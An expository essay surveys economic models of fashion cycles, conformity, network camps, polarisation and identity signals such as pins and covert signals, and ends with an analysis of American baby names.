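*Design Innovation and Fashion Cycles* (Pesendorfer, 1993) adds a designer who profits from the chase. People use a fashionable item to show a hidden trait, such as wealth, and to recognise it in others. As Pesendorfer explained in a later reply to critics, the item works as a signal while its price is high enough that only the wealthy want to buy it. The designer then gradually lowers the price to sell to everyone else, which weakens the signal. Once enough people own the old design, the designer can profit by launching a new one at a high price.

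Suppose a tenth of the population is wealthy and all of them own a certain coat. If nobody else has one, owning the coat proves that a person is wealthy. If half of everyone else buys it too, only 10 of every 55 owners are wealthy, or 18%. Wealthy people then have a reason to buy a new coat, even if they have nothing against the old one.

In this model a seller introduces new styles, whereas conformists and nonconformists keep switching without one. Including a seller helps to explain clothes, which companies design and sell, but not baby names, which nobody sells. Coelho, Klein and McClure (2004), in *Fashion Cycles in Economics*, object more broadly that it is unclear what the model is supposed to explain, and that its story has too little to do with the facts. Their criticism is a reason to look for predictions on which the accounts disagree.

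### Telling fixed types from mixed motives

Endless change doesn't show which account is right, since all of them can produce it. They differ more in what they predict about individuals.

| | Mixed motives in each person | Fixed types | Classes and a designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who adopts a new style early** | Varies with whom people observe | Mostly nonconformists | The wealthy, at a high price |
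| **Where people go when a style gets crowded** | To something similar but less common | To whatever is rare | To the new expensive design |
| **A well-mixed group that moves one at a time** | Settles | May never settle if most are nonconformists | New designs keep arriving |

*Chunky Shoes* (1998) works out the order in which people adopt a new style when they range continuously from strong nonconformists to strong conformists. The most nonconformist people adopt it first. As it spreads, it appeals to the "wanna be's" and later to conformists. If the same people are early in one trend after another, that is only weak evidence of fixed differences between people, because people with mixed motives may also be early repeatedly if they always observe the same large crowd.

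The kind of change people make is more informative. Parents with mixed motives who find that Emily has become too common might choose Emma, while nonconformist parents would be just as happy with Wynona. This difference is visible only when people have many options, because with just red and blue, everybody who leaves one colour moves to the other. Golman and colleagues raise a related objection to explaining fashion with games like matching pennies, which they think have too few strategies to produce unpredictable booms and busts.

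A more direct test would be to observe the same person in a different setting. Suppose two thirds of the people Ann observes wear red, and she wears red too. She then joins a much larger circle in which the share is the same. If she is a conformist, she will stay in red. If she has mixed motives and is bothered by the number of people who match her, she may now prefer blue. But if she is bothered by the share who match her, she will stay in red and look like a conformist in both circles.

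## When separate camps persist

On a network, people who want only to match their neighbours can stay divided for ever if each camp keeps mostly to itself and no identity lies between the two. This can happen even though, as Golman and colleagues remark, we might expect society to become uniform if people wanted only to conform. The no-gap argument ruled out separate camps in the well-mixed identity game, so a model with lasting camps has to change something about that game. Any of several quite different changes is enough.

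### Enough links inside the group

Suppose there are two groups of five friends. Within each group everyone observes everyone else. Ann, in one group, and Ben, in the other, also observe each other, but there are no other links between the groups. People choose red or blue and want only to match as many neighbours as possible. Ann's group wears red and Ben's wears blue. Ann has four neighbours in red and one in blue, so she stays in red, and Ben stays in blue for the same reason. The other eight see only their own colour. Nobody can match more neighbours by switching, so both colours last.

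In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) calls a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of their neighbours inside it. Both groups of five are 0.8-cohesive because their least attached members, Ann and Ben, each have 80% of their neighbours in their own group. Morris's general condition is that when a match is worth the same in either colour, both colours can last if the population can be divided into two groups that are each at least 0.5-cohesive.

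The condition changes if one colour is better. Suppose a person prefers red once a share q of their neighbours wear it. Red and blue can then coexist if the red group is q-cohesive and the blue group is (1 − q)-cohesive. If a match in red is worth three times as much as a match in blue, q is 0.25, so the blue group needs a cohesion of 0.75. Its cohesion is 0.8, so it keeps the worse colour. Its members would start switching to red only if a match in red were worth more than four times as much as a match in blue.

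A camp can also survive losing a member. If Ann had links to all five people in the blue group, only four of her nine neighbours would wear red, and she would switch to blue. Each of her old friends would then have three neighbours in red and one in blue, so they would keep wearing red, leaving four people in red and six in blue.

Morris proves that, in an infinite population, two equally good conventions can always coexist if the number of people within k steps of a person grows more slowly than exponentially with k. Growth tends to be this slow when people's friends know one another. He cites a study of junior high school pupils in which networks of best and second-best friends grew much more slowly than networks of seventh- and eighth-best friends. Lasting camps therefore seem more likely where people take their cues from close friends than from acquaintances, although slow growth is not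 necessary for conventions to coexist.

With only two colours, a wish to stand out weakens camps like these. If the mixed-motive payoff counts matches, Ann and Ben want to leave their camps once λ passes 0.2, and their friends do once it passes 0.25. If people respond instead to the share of their neighbours who match them, the camps last until λ passes 1.

### Positions in between

Red and blue leave no room for compromise. On a continuous scale there is plenty, and under conformity alone each person's best reply is exactly the average of their neighbours. Consider whoever has the highest position in an equilibrium. Their neighbours' average can be that high only if every neighbour is at the same position. The same is then true of the neighbours' neighbours, and so on through the network. A connected network of mutual links therefore has only uniform equilibria, however cohesive its groups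 are. (One-way links allow exceptions. Two groups who watch only their own members can stay at 0 and 10 for ever, with people who watch both somewhere between them.)

Agreement can take a while. If Ann's group starts at 0 and Ben's at 10, and everyone moves to their neighbours' average at the same time, the gap takes nine or ten rounds to halve. It would take longer if the groups were larger but still had only one link between them. Someone who watched for only a few rounds could conclude that the camps were permanent.

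Separate camps can be permanent if people have to choose whole numbers, because a pull of less than half a step doesn't move anybody. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, with Ann's group at (0, 0, 0, 0, 2) and Ben's at (8, 10, 10, 10, 10), where Ann is at 2 and Ben is at 8.

| | Neighbours' average | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann, at 2** | 1.6 | 2 |
| **Ann's friends, at 0** | 0.5 | 0 or 1 |
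| **Ben, at 8** | 8.4 | 8 |
| **Ben's friends, at 10** | 9.5 | 9 or 10 |

Nobody can gain by moving, so this is an equilibrium, but it is fragile because Ann's friends would do just as well at 1. If one of them moved there, the average facing the other three would rise to 0.75, and they would want to follow. Camps slightly closer together are more secure. With (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and (7, 8, 8, 8, 8), anyone who moved would be worse off.

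The gap in these examples depends on the size of a step. If steps were half as large, the second pattern would keep the main camps 4 units apart instead of 8. An analyst who finds lasting camps in a simulation of conformity on a numbered scale should therefore run it again with finer steps to check whether rounding causes them.

A wish to stand out spreads people within each camp but does not necessarily join the two camps. With λ = 1.5, one equilibrium is (0, 0, 1, 1, 2) and (8, 9, 9, 10, 10), again with Ann at 2 and Ben at 8. Ann is at her neighbours' average and matches nobody. Her friends at 0 would be at their neighbours' average if they moved to 1, but two people are already there. Moving would reduce the distance penalty by 1 but add a match, which carries a penalty of 1.5.

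This wish draws people into the gap in the well-mixed game, but not here, because most people's neighbours are all in their own camp. If people could also choose whom to observe, even the link between Ann and Ben might disappear, and then nothing would pull the camps together.

### Learning from approval and disapproval

An analyst can use cohesion to work out which divisions can last, but not how a population would become divided, since everybody wearing red is also an equilibrium. Banisch and Olbrich (2017), in *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback*, describe people who start with random leanings and learn which of two opinions is well received.

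Each person keeps a score for each opinion. At every step, a randomly chosen person expresses an opinion to a random neighbour, usually the one with the higher score but the other one 10% of the time. The neighbour replies with their own preferred opinion. The reply counts as 1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree, and

new score = 0.95 × old score + 0.05 × reply

A score of 0.2 therefore rises to 0.24 after agreement and falls to 0.14 after disagreement. The score for the opinion that wasn't expressed stays the same.

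If the neighbours' opinions don't change, a person's score for an opinion settles around the share of neighbours who agree with it minus the share who disagree. If red and blue were opinions, Ann's scores would settle around 0.6 for red and −0.6 for blue, and her friends' around 1 and −1. People whose neighbours all agree with them become completely convinced, even if those neighbours only slightly prefer the opinion, because people hear which opinion their neighbours prefer but not how strongly. With only two opinions to choose from, the camps can't move further apart, but their members can become much more certain.

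In one simulation, 100 people had links to those who lived near them. Convictions weakened at first, since most people met both opinions about equally often. Then neighbours began to agree with one another and grew more confident. In larger simulations with 500 people, for a range of link distances, almost every run ended in disagreement even though the network was connected. On random networks of 200 people with no neighbourhoods, the population reached agreement whenever the network was connected. Communities within the network seem to matter more here than the number of links.

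Because people learn the payoffs of a matching game, Banisch and Olbrich can use Morris's condition with a threshold of one half. Two opinions are stable if everyone has at least half of their neighbours in their own camp. To test this, they built pairs of communities, linking two people with probability 1 − p if they belonged to the same community and p if they belonged to different ones. For large communities of equal size, the condition fails when p reaches 0.5. They started each pair fully divided and checked whether it stayed that way.

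The condition predicted the results fairly well when people learned slowly. With 50 people in each community and the learning rate of 0.05 used above, the camps collapsed at a noticeably lower p. A fast learner gives more weight to the last few conversations, so a run of disagreements can convert someone with barely half their neighbours inside the camp, and others may follow. Sometimes the camps lasted when the calculation predicted they would collapse. A person with most of their links on the other side could change camps, as Ann did when she had five blue neighbours, leaving two slightly different but cohesive groups.

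Nobody in this model gains by being different. Disagreement is unpleasant, and people stay in their camps because they meet less of it there.

### When an identity is hard to live up to

So far, people in a camp have all valued its identity equally. The October 2026 version of *Endogenous Identity in a Social Network*, in which each identity comes with a status and a prescribed level of activity, also lets people differ in ability and gives them a fixed benefit from each neighbour who shares their identity. A person stays with identity A rather than B if

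(neighbours in A) − (neighbours in B) ≥ C

Here C, the switching cost, is how much better B would suit the person if neighbours didn't matter, divided by the value of one neighbour. If C is 2, the person needs at least two more neighbours in A than in B. If C is negative, A would suit them better even if neighbours didn't matter. A set of choices is an equilibrium if everyone passes this test against every alternative.

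C depends on other people's choices, because those choices set the standard a person has to keep up with. A new friendship inside a camp can therefore split it, even if the person who leaves has the same friends as before. In one example, Ann has an ability of 1, and her two friends, who don't know each other, have abilities of 3. All three choose A, the more demanding identity. Ann has two neighbours in A and none in B, and her C is about 1.4, so she stays. Then her friends become friends with each other. If everyone kept the same identity, the two friends would encourage each other to do more, raising their activity from 1.86 to 2.04, and Ann would have to work harder to keep up. Her C rises to about 2.4, which is more than the two neighbours she has in A, so she leaves for B and her activity falls from 1.63 to 0.83.

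Another example keeps the network fixed and raises the abilities of three people. Identity A has higher status than B but prescribes an activity of 3, compared with 0.5 for B. A person with no neighbours to consider would be better off choosing A only if their ability was above about 0.87. At the lowest abilities, the only equilibrium has both identities. At intermediate abilities there is also an equilibrium in which everyone chooses A, and at the highest abilities that is the only one left. So whether camps last depends on people's abilities as well as on who knows whom.

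If everyone has the same ability, people with the same identity all do the same amount, and C no longer depends on who has chosen what. The condition then resembles cohesion, except that it uses the difference between the numbers of neighbours in each camp instead of a share. Suppose that in the two groups of five, A's advantage for everyone is worth 2.5 neighbours. Ben has four neighbours in B and one in A, a difference of three, so he keeps B. If he had twice as many of each, the difference would be six, and B could persist even if A's advantage were much larger. In Morris's game, the better colour makes every match more valuable, so doubling the number of links would not affect the choice.

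Splitting into camps can leave people worse off than when they were all in one. In a six-person example, everyone starts in B, and then A becomes better by the value of 1.5 neighbours. Someone with only one friend switches, that friend follows, and the other four stay. Total payoff falls from 16 to 15, because the friend's two links to people in B no longer benefit anyone. The friend's payoff drops from 3 to 2.5, although switching was the right choice once the first person had left.

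The model may help explain a 2013 experiment in which Carrell, Sacerdote and West grouped low-achieving students with high-scoring peers who were supposed to help them. The low achievers did worse, and students formed more uniform subgroups within the groups. A numerical version of the model produces the same pattern when the low achievers give up a demanding identity. But the experiment didn't measure how students saw themselves, so this remains one possible explanation.

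In this model, people keep an unattractive identity because their neighbours share it. If people also disliked each match, as in the exact-match game, having a neighbour with the same identity would benefit them less. Their choices would then depend more on differences in status and difficulty and less on the network.

### When people avoid the other group

*Inequality, Identity, and Partisanship* (Stewart, Plotkin and McCarty, 2021) uses "polarisation" differently, to mean how far people choose partners from their own group. Two groups could hold identical opinions and still be polarised in this sense.

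In this model, dealing with an outsider yields more on average but is riskier. With the standard numbers, a deal inside the group always yields 1. A deal with a willing outsider yields 2 but succeeds only 60% of the time, for an average of 1.2. If a share a of outsiders are willing, approaching one yields 1.2a on average. For people who care only about the average, that is better than 1 only if a is above five sixths. So there are two stable outcomes: either everyone is willing to deal with outsiders, because doing so yields more on average, or nobody is, because any approach would be refused.

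When enough people are risk-averse, high polarisation is the only stable outcome. Someone who will lose their home if they earn nothing this month should take the certain 1 over a 60% chance of 2, even if every outsider is willing. When times improve, they would again do better with a willing outsider, but there are none left to approach, so a temporary downturn can leave a lasting division. More hardship doesn't always mean more polarisation, though. In the model, people so badly off that only a big win would help them prefer the riskier deals with outsiders.

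Stewart and colleagues then add political parties. Group membership is fixed, but people can change party. If they consider both group and party when choosing partners, the groups sort into separate parties. American survey data from 1964 to 2016 fit this model. Among white respondents, favouritism towards white people fell while hostility towards the other party grew, and race came to predict party preference better. However, these three trends are weak evidence for this mechanism because many other things changed over the same half-century.

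They also simulated redistribution between a rich group and a poor one. Enough of it kept polarisation from developing, but low or intermediate amounts could make matters worse. Redistribution did not undo polarisation once it was established. Reversing it took a shock, or enough people changing their behaviour at the same time, and fewer people were needed when the economy was better.

In this model, as in the learning model, nobody wants to be different from the other group. People avoid outsiders because they can't risk a failed deal or don't expect outsiders to accept a deal.

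### Wanting to differ from the other camp

A wish to differ from the other group can push camps apart even when everyone observes everyone. Suppose people know who belongs to which group, perhaps from the kind of marker discussed in the next section, and each person has this payoff:

−(distance from own group's average)² + κ(distance from other group's average)²

where κ (kappa) is a number between 0 and 1. If we treat the averages as fixed, each person's best position is beyond their own group's average, on the side away from the other group, by κ/(1 − κ) times the gap between the groups. With κ = 0.2 and a gap of 2, everyone wants to be 0.5 further out. When they move, the gap grows and so does the push, until both groups reach the ends of the scale. If people instead want to be a fixed distance from the other group, say 4, the groups can settle 4 apart. The no-gap argument doesn't apply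 in either case, because people no longer all prefer to be closer to the average of everyone else.

It is unclear whether people move away from those who disagree with them. Banisch and Olbrich note that several models of polarisation assume they do, but cite a 2016 experiment by Takács and colleagues that found no sign of it. Participants did seem to move apart when their opinions were already very similar, which looks more like a wish not to be identical to their peers. The experiment concerned opinions, and tastes may be different. In Berger and Heath's account, people give up a style when outsiders adopt it, which is much closer to moving away from another group.

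How to reunite two camps depends largely on whether people are repelled by the other camp. Banisch and Olbrich describe earlier simulations by Flache and Macy in which long-distance links encouraged agreement if people only influenced one another positively, but increased polarisation if they could also repel one another.

Bisin and Verdier (2026), in *Economic Models of Identity Formation and Cultural Transmission*, reach a similar conclusion about contact between racial groups. In one model they adapt, people can't change their group, but they can either treat race as unimportant or favour their own group and act against the other. The second attitude is partly a defence, so it becomes more useful as it spreads in the other group. More contact reduces this attitude when it is rare in both groups, but when it is common, more contact leads to more hostile encounters and the attitude spreads.

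In another model in their survey, members of a minority can adopt either a mainstream identity or one that opposes the mainstream, and those who oppose it can make an effort to assert their identity. If the effort mainly improves encounters with people like themselves, it is worth more when the identity is common, and there may be several long-run outcomes, depending on where the community starts. If it mainly makes encounters with mainstream people less unpleasant, it is worth more when the identity is rare, and the community tends towards a single mixture in which both identities survive. In this second case, distinctiveness keeps a minority identity from dying out without moving anyone further from the mainstream.

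Conformity can also move people's traits further apart if parents try to counteract its effect on their children. Bisin and Verdier describe a model by Michaeli and Wu in which a child acts halfway between the trait the parents instil and the population's average behaviour. If the average is 5, a parent at 6 who wants the child to act at 6 has to instil a trait of 7, since 6 is halfway between 5 and 7. When that child becomes a parent and wants the next child to act at 7, the trait has to be 9. If parents below the average do the same in the other direction, the two sides move further apart with each generation until they reach the ends of the scale.

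If parents care enough about the discomfort of standing out, they will not push their children like this, and the population converges. But if families can choose where to live, those with low traits gather in one neighbourhood and those with high traits in another. Children then feel pressure only from their neighbours, and each neighbourhood converges on its own norm.

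## Signals that help people coordinate with their own kind

Groups that have settled on different norms still have to deal with each other. When two people meet, each must choose a norm, often without knowing which one the other will follow. A visible marker, such as an accent or a badge, can help them coordinate. It is useful only because other people act differently when they see it.

### When a minority can keep its own convention

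Suppose strangers meet at random and greet each other with a handshake or a bow. Most people prefer handshakes, but a minority prefers bows. If both people use the same greeting, each gets a benefit of 1 + α if they prefer it and 1 if they don't. If they use different greetings, both get 0. The number α measures how strongly people prefer one greeting over the other. *The Evolution of Identity Signals for Coordination in Diverse Societies* (Gabriel, Bell and Smaldino, 2026) calls this kind of game Bach or Stravinsky, after two friends who want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers.

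Suppose that nobody can tell who prefers what, and that everyone uses their own favourite greeting. If the minority's share of the population is m, a minority member who bows gets (1 + α)m on average. Shaking hands would pay 1 − m. The minority therefore keeps bowing if (1 + α)m ≥ 1 − m, which gives

m ≥ 1/(2 + α)

The threshold is 40% if α is 0.5, a third if α is 1, and 10% if α is 8. Below it, minority members do better by using the majority's greeting, even with one another.

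A minority above the threshold can keep its greeting but may be worse off for doing so. With α = 0.5 and a minority of 45%, someone who bows gets 0.675 on average. Switching alone would lower that to 0.55, but if the whole minority switched, each member would get 1.

If people switch greetings one at a time, and only when switching raises their own payoff, they always reach an equilibrium, because this game has a potential function. The four-step test shows this. When two people take turns switching between two greetings until both are back where they started, their gains sum to the difference between their totals for the two greetings. Everyone's total is 2 + α, so the sum is zero. If some people have stronger preferences than others, dividing each person's gains by their own total gives a weighted potential.

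The potential also shows that separate greetings are fragile. They have a higher Φ than universal handshakes only if m is above 2/(2 + α), which is twice the m they need to last. With α = 0.5 that is 80%, which no minority can reach. If people followed the logit rule and rarely made mistakes, universal handshakes would therefore prevail most of the time.

### What a reliable signal adds

Now suppose that everyone who prefers bowing wears a pin. People can then use their favourite greeting with their own type and agree on one greeting for mixed meetings. The table gives average payoffs for α = 0.5 and a minority of 45%, leaving out any cost of the pin.

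| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| **No pins, each type uses its own greeting** | 0.675 | 0.825 |
| **No pins, everyone shakes hands** | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Pins, handshakes in mixed meetings** | 1.225 | 1.5 |
| **Pins, bows in mixed meetings** | 1.5 | 1.275 |

The pins prevent failed greetings, but they don't determine which type gives way in mixed meetings. The total payoff is the same whichever type gives way, because one person in each mixed meeting gets 1.5 and the other gets 1.

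Pins can also help a minority that is too small to keep its greeting without them. People who prefer bows may make up only 30% of the population but all of the pin wearers. If some of the majority started wearing pins and still shook hands, the earlier threshold would apply among the wearers. With α = 0.5, bowing to someone with a pin would still be worthwhile as long as at least 40% of wearers preferred to bow.

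If people shake hands in mixed meetings, the majority gains nothing from the pins and can ignore them. A minority member gains α in each meeting with another wearer. If a share x of the minority already wears pins and a pin costs c per meeting, it is worth wearing one when

αmx > c

With α = 0.5, m = 0.3 and c = 0.01, about 7% of the minority must wear pins before another member gains by wearing one. The first person to wear a pin is worse off, because nobody yet treats it as a reason to bow.

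### Who learns the signals

Gabriel and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 to see which of these arrangements people reach. Each person's preferences are fixed, but their strategy can change. A strategy consists of a signal to display and a greeting to use in response to each signal, so with two signals and two greetings there are eight strategies. Everyone starts with a random strategy. Strategies that earn more become more common among people with the same preferences, and a few people switch strategies by chance.

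Without signals, the population usually settled on the larger type's greeting, unless the types were similar in size or had strong preferences. With two free signals, people usually learned to use their favourite greeting with their own type and a shared one in mixed meetings. When one type was larger, its greeting was more likely to become the shared one. In the remaining runs, the signals never acquired meaning and everyone always used the same greeting. Gabriel and colleagues don't treat the arrangement with the highest total payoff as fair, since the smaller type often has to learn two greetings and the larger type only one.

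When using signals reduced payoffs by 0.01 per meeting, larger groups often ignored them. A less accommodating group could change this. In one version, people from the cities of Umma and Kish got some benefit from the Akkadian greeting, but Akkadians got nothing from any greeting except their own. When Akkadians made up about a third of the population, people from Umma had more reason to use signals, because they needed to know when to switch to the Akkadian greeting. But in one common outcome, they still ignored signals, and every meeting between them and Akkadians failed.

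*Signals of belonging* (Macanovic, Tsvetkova and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar difference between minorities and majorities in a model of trust. Norms that require a costly signal emerge more often in minority groups than in majority groups, while norms that require a free signal can emerge in groups of any size.

For these results, Gabriel and colleagues assume that people copy successful members of their own type, as children might copy adults in their community, but meet people of every type once they are adults. They got similar results when people learned from their own experience instead. But preferences stay fixed in both versions, so the model can't show whether a minority that always shakes hands in public eventually comes to prefer it.

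### Groups within groups

People can also display several signals at once. Suppose the people of Girsu are a devout offshoot of the people of Lagash. They prefer their own greeting but like the Lagash greeting second best. If everyone can display only one signal, people from Lagash have to learn to use the Lagash greeting with anyone who displays the Girsu signal. If people can display two, those from Girsu can display the Lagash signal alongside their own. People from Lagash then treat them as fellow Lagashites without having to learn anything new.

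In the simulations, people found the best arrangement much more often with two kinds of signal, even though people from Girsu had to give up some of their payoff for each. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that each further level of nesting requires another kind of signal.

Groups can also overlap. In another version, the peoples of Umma and Lagash reject each other's greetings, while the people of Kish accept both. The people of Kish usually learned to wear both signs, whether they simply belonged to both groups or also had a greeting of their own that they preferred to either. To tell these two cases apart, a researcher would have to watch how two people from Kish greet each other as well as record their signs.

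This matters for groups whose concerns are more than a combination of other groups' concerns. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of Black feminists in the United States, who organised around issues that neither mainstream feminism nor the Black civil rights movement addressed. In the model, a small group like this is less likely to develop its own greeting because its members rarely meet each other.

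### How an arbitrary marker acquires a meaning

If a marker helps only when it already predicts behaviour, something must first link the two. In 2003, the anthropologists Richard McElreath and Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson proposed that migration could create this link. In their model, people use markers to find partners, not to decide how to treat a partner they have already met. People do better with someone who shares their norm, tend to interact with others who have the same marker, and copy those who are successful.

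Suppose that 90% of people in one village bow and 90% wear red, while in another village only 10% bow and 10% wear red. Within each village the two traits are unrelated, so colour doesn't help predict who bows. If the villages are equally large and mix completely, 82% of people in red bow, compared with 18% of the others, because most people in red come from the village where bowing is common.

People who use this clue to choose partners have more successful meetings, so others copy them. The connection between greeting and colour grows stronger when people copy both from the same person, but disappears if they often copy each from a different person. In the simulations, groups with lasting differences in norms usually developed different markers, unless this separate copying was too common or people paid too little attention to markers when choosing partners. Groups with the same norms never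 developed different markers.

The model predicts that ethnic markers should be strongest near borders, where people with different norms meet. Some data from the Lake Baringo region of Kenya fit this prediction, but they are too limited to test it properly.

Others had proposed that ethnic markers exist to help generous people find one another. McElreath, Boyd and Richerson object that a selfish person could wear the marker and accept help without giving any. A false marker usually brings no such advantage in a coordination game, since someone who intends to shake hands, for example, gains nothing by attracting people who bow.

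### Triangles and circles

In *The Coevolution of Cultural Groups and Ingroup Favoritism*, Efferson, Lalive and Fehr (2008) tested whether people would give meaning to arbitrary markers. They put players into populations of ten, each split into two subpopulations of five. Partners who both chose A got 41 points each in one subpopulation and 21 in the other, and the payoffs for B were reversed. Partners who chose differently got 1 point each.

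In each of 80 rounds, players chose A or B, along with a triangle or a circle. One randomly chosen player from each subpopulation then moved to the other. Nobody knew who had moved or which subpopulation they were in. Players could then ask for a partner with the same shape or accept a random one from their current subpopulation.

Suppose everyone chose the letter that earned the most points where they were before the move. A player who did not move would then match a random partner three times in four and earn an average of 31 points. If shapes predicted choices perfectly, asking for a partner with the same shape would raise that average to 41.

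In the final five rounds, 87% of players asked for someone with the same shape. In a control treatment where the experimenters reassigned shapes at random each round, about half did. Average payoffs were 27.5 points per round with chosen shapes and 20.8 with random ones. Players tended to keep their letter and shape after a successful round, which strengthened the connection between letters and shapes.

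Asking for a partner with the same shape was free, so some players may have done it without seeing much benefit. In a second experiment, players who asked for such a partner paid 1 point each time they got one. About 55–60% still asked in later rounds. Only 15–25% asked when A and B had the same payoffs everywhere, or when players had to keep their first shape throughout.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can come to prefer their own kind because it helps them coordinate. The few who kept paying when shapes had no use may have had a weak taste for similar partners, as Efferson and colleagues suggest. Conclusions about ethnic groups are harder to draw because ethnic markers may also be tied to memories of conflict or differences in power. The treatment with permanent shapes also suggests that a trait people cannot change may be a poor guide to their norms, which they can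 change.

### When it pays to be recognised only by similar people

Everyone could see the signals discussed so far. People similar to the sender understand a covert signal, while others miss it. Examples include a joke that depends on shared knowledge and a political phrase with a special meaning for some listeners. *The Evolution of Covert Signaling* (Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath, 2018) examines when people should prefer covert signals to open ones.

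In this model, people sometimes choose their partners and sometimes have to work with whoever is available. When they can choose, an open signal works better because it attracts similar people and keeps others away. When they have no choice, an open signal can hurt them because it also reveals differences, and a partner who dislikes them makes the work harder.

Suppose an open signal reaches a share R of everyone, and a covert signal reaches a smaller share r of similar people and nobody else. Let s be the share of people who are similar to the sender. Some receivers are generous and stay neutral towards anyone whose signal they haven't noticed. A share h are churlish and dislike anyone who hasn't shown that they are similar. If people also dislike anyone who openly shows that they are different, the share of people who dislike the sender is

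R(1 − s) + h(1 − R) with an open signal

h(1 − rs) with a covert signal

The covert signal makes fewer enemies if

h < (1 − s)/(1 − sr/R)

With s = 0.2, R = 0.8 and r = 0.4, an open signal leads 64% of people to dislike the sender when every receiver is generous, while a covert signal leads nobody to. When every receiver is churlish, 84% dislike the sender after an open signal and 92% after a covert one, because more similar people notice the open signal. The covert signal leads fewer people to dislike the sender as long as less than 89% of receivers are churlish. If 80% of people were similar instead of 20%, that limit would fall to 33%.

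Covert signals can also make people miss out on friendships, because similar people don't always notice them. *Evolution of Cooperation via Covert Signaling*, by the same authors, gives a simpler condition for when covert signals are better, assuming that people can't choose their partners and all receivers are generous. Suppose a fifth of people are similar, and similar people notice covert signals half as often as open ones. Covert signals are then better unless the extra benefit of being liked is more than eight times the benefit of not being disliked. If four fifths of people are similar, the limit falls to half the benefit of not being disliked.

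Open markers suit groups whose members can avoid each other without losing much, while covert ones suit groups whose members differ but have to cooperate. Smaldino and colleagues find that both kinds can also persist together. Covert signals last only if they are so easy to miss that failing to notice one doesn't reveal a difference.

Van der Does, Galesic and colleagues tested this theory with Twitter posts about the 2020 US presidential election. According to a UC Merced announcement, covert political signals were more common when people thought their audience was politically diverse. This fits the model, although people with diverse audiences may differ in other ways, such as how strongly they hold their views.

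Outsiders may learn to read a covert signal if they have enough reason to. Dunivin and Smaldino (2024) argue in *Dynamics of covert signaling* that such signals may then soon stop being covert. A group that needs secrecy may therefore have to keep inventing new signals, which would be another reason styles and slang change.

### When a useful practice marks the wrong group

Some practices help everyone who adopts them but also become associated with a group. Smaldino, Janssen, Hillis and Bednar modelled this in 2017 with two groups whose members dislike being mistaken for members of the other group. They found that this aversion can delay or suppress a beneficial practice in one group, even if both groups would otherwise adopt it equally readily.

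Suppose Ann's and Ben's groups are equally large, and everyone gains 2 from a practice such as cycling to work. Ann loses 3 if she is taken for a member of Ben's group. Everyone in Ben's group already cycles, as does a share s of Ann's group. An observer who sees a cyclist will assign probability 1/(1 + s) to that person belonging to Ben's group, while anyone who doesn't cycle clearly belongs to Ann's. Ann's expected loss from being misidentified when she cycles is therefore 3/(1 + s), so she gains by cycling only if more than half of her group already does.

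Both groups could cycle in equilibrium, but Ann's group can also remain without cycling, even though it would benefit all its members. Everyone in her group would cycle regardless of the others if cycling were worth more than 3. If it were worth less than 1.5, Ann would refuse even if everyone else in both groups cycled, because refusing would identify her as a member of her own group.

By the same reasoning, a campaign that persuades one member of Ann's group at a time may fail, because each new cyclist still looks like a member of Ben's group. Persuading more than half of Ann's group together would change what cycling signals. Making cycling more useful would also help. *Identity Signaling with Social Capital* similarly concludes that a product reveals little about its owner's identity when its practical benefits are large enough to dominate everyone's choice. For example, people of every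 type have a practical reason to buy a good lawnmower.

### When others want to copy the signal

A marker that is easy to acquire can work when both groups want observers to tell them apart, but problems arise when one group wants to pass for the other. In their model in *Identity Signaling with Social Capital*, Berger, Ho and Joshi call the people who want to pass "imitators" and the people they copy "insiders". Imitators are like Al, who wanted to match Bea, and insiders are like Bea, who wanted to differ from Al.

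Suppose being taken for an insider brings anyone a benefit of 2. If wearing a marker imposes a burden of 0.1 on everyone, imitators will copy it until it no longer identifies insiders. If the burden is 1 for insiders and 3 for imitators, only insiders will wear it. The difference in burden protects the marker, since imitators would still copy one that imposed a burden of 1 on everyone.

The model therefore combines coordination with costly signalling. Groups need a costly marker only when outsiders want to pass as members. The marker may require money, pain (as with a tattoo) or time (as with specialised slang). Slang is especially useful to insiders because they learn it from one another and can then use it with almost no effort.

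Markers that take little money or effort to use can also work for a while if imitators need time to learn them. In the model, people have to see someone use a style before they can copy it properly. Insiders may adopt a style, lose interest when too many imitators learn it, and leave the imitators with a marker that no longer impresses anyone. Groups with few imitators, or little contact with them, can keep a style longer. Berger, Ho and Joshi offer this as a reason many trends begin in marginalised groups, which is hard to explain if people copy only those of higher status.

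### Distinctive as a group

In the exact-match game, Ann's payoff falls by λ whenever another person she observes adopts her identity, whoever that person is. With a marker, the effect depends on who adopts it. Suppose again that α is 0.5 and Ann wears a pin to show that she prefers bows. If another person who prefers bows starts wearing one, Ann gets 1.5 instead of 1 when they meet. If someone who always shakes hands starts wearing one, Ann bows to them by mistake and gets 0 instead of 1.

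Ann therefore wants her group to be distinctive, but she doesn't want to be distinctive within it. This is closer to Brewer's idea of distinctiveness than to that of Golman and colleagues. Her only reason for wanting outsiders to look different is that they act differently, so she need not dislike them or benefit from being different.

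## Checking the assumed motives against behaviour

Every model so far starts from an assumption about what people want. Different motives can produce the same fashion cycle or the same pair of camps, so a model that reproduces the pattern is weak evidence for the motive it assumes. Birth records, experiments and surveys of friends provide more direct evidence, though each leaves room for other explanations.

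### A century of American names

Golman and colleagues checked their payoff against the names Americans gave their babies from 1880 to 2020. They used a language model, fastText, to represent each name as a list of 300 numbers, with similar lists for related names such as Jesse and Jessie. They then calculated the average list for each year and each name's distance from it.

If parents want to fit in, names closer to the average should be more popular. Across names in the same year, the correlation between distance from the average and popularity was −0.13, averaged over all years. For individual names followed over time, the average correlation was −0.29. Wynona, for example, was closer to the average in the early 20th century, when its popularity was rising, than in the middle of the century, when its popularity was falling.

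Both correlations have the expected sign, but they are weak. A correlation of −0.13 means that distance accounts for less than 2% of the variation in popularity. The −0.29 is an average of correlations that vary widely between names, with a standard deviation of 0.38. If those correlations roughly followed a bell curve, more than a fifth of names were more popular when they were further from the average. Both results are statistically significant, but the tests treat years and names as independent, even though most names carry over from one year to the next and all names in a given year share the same average.

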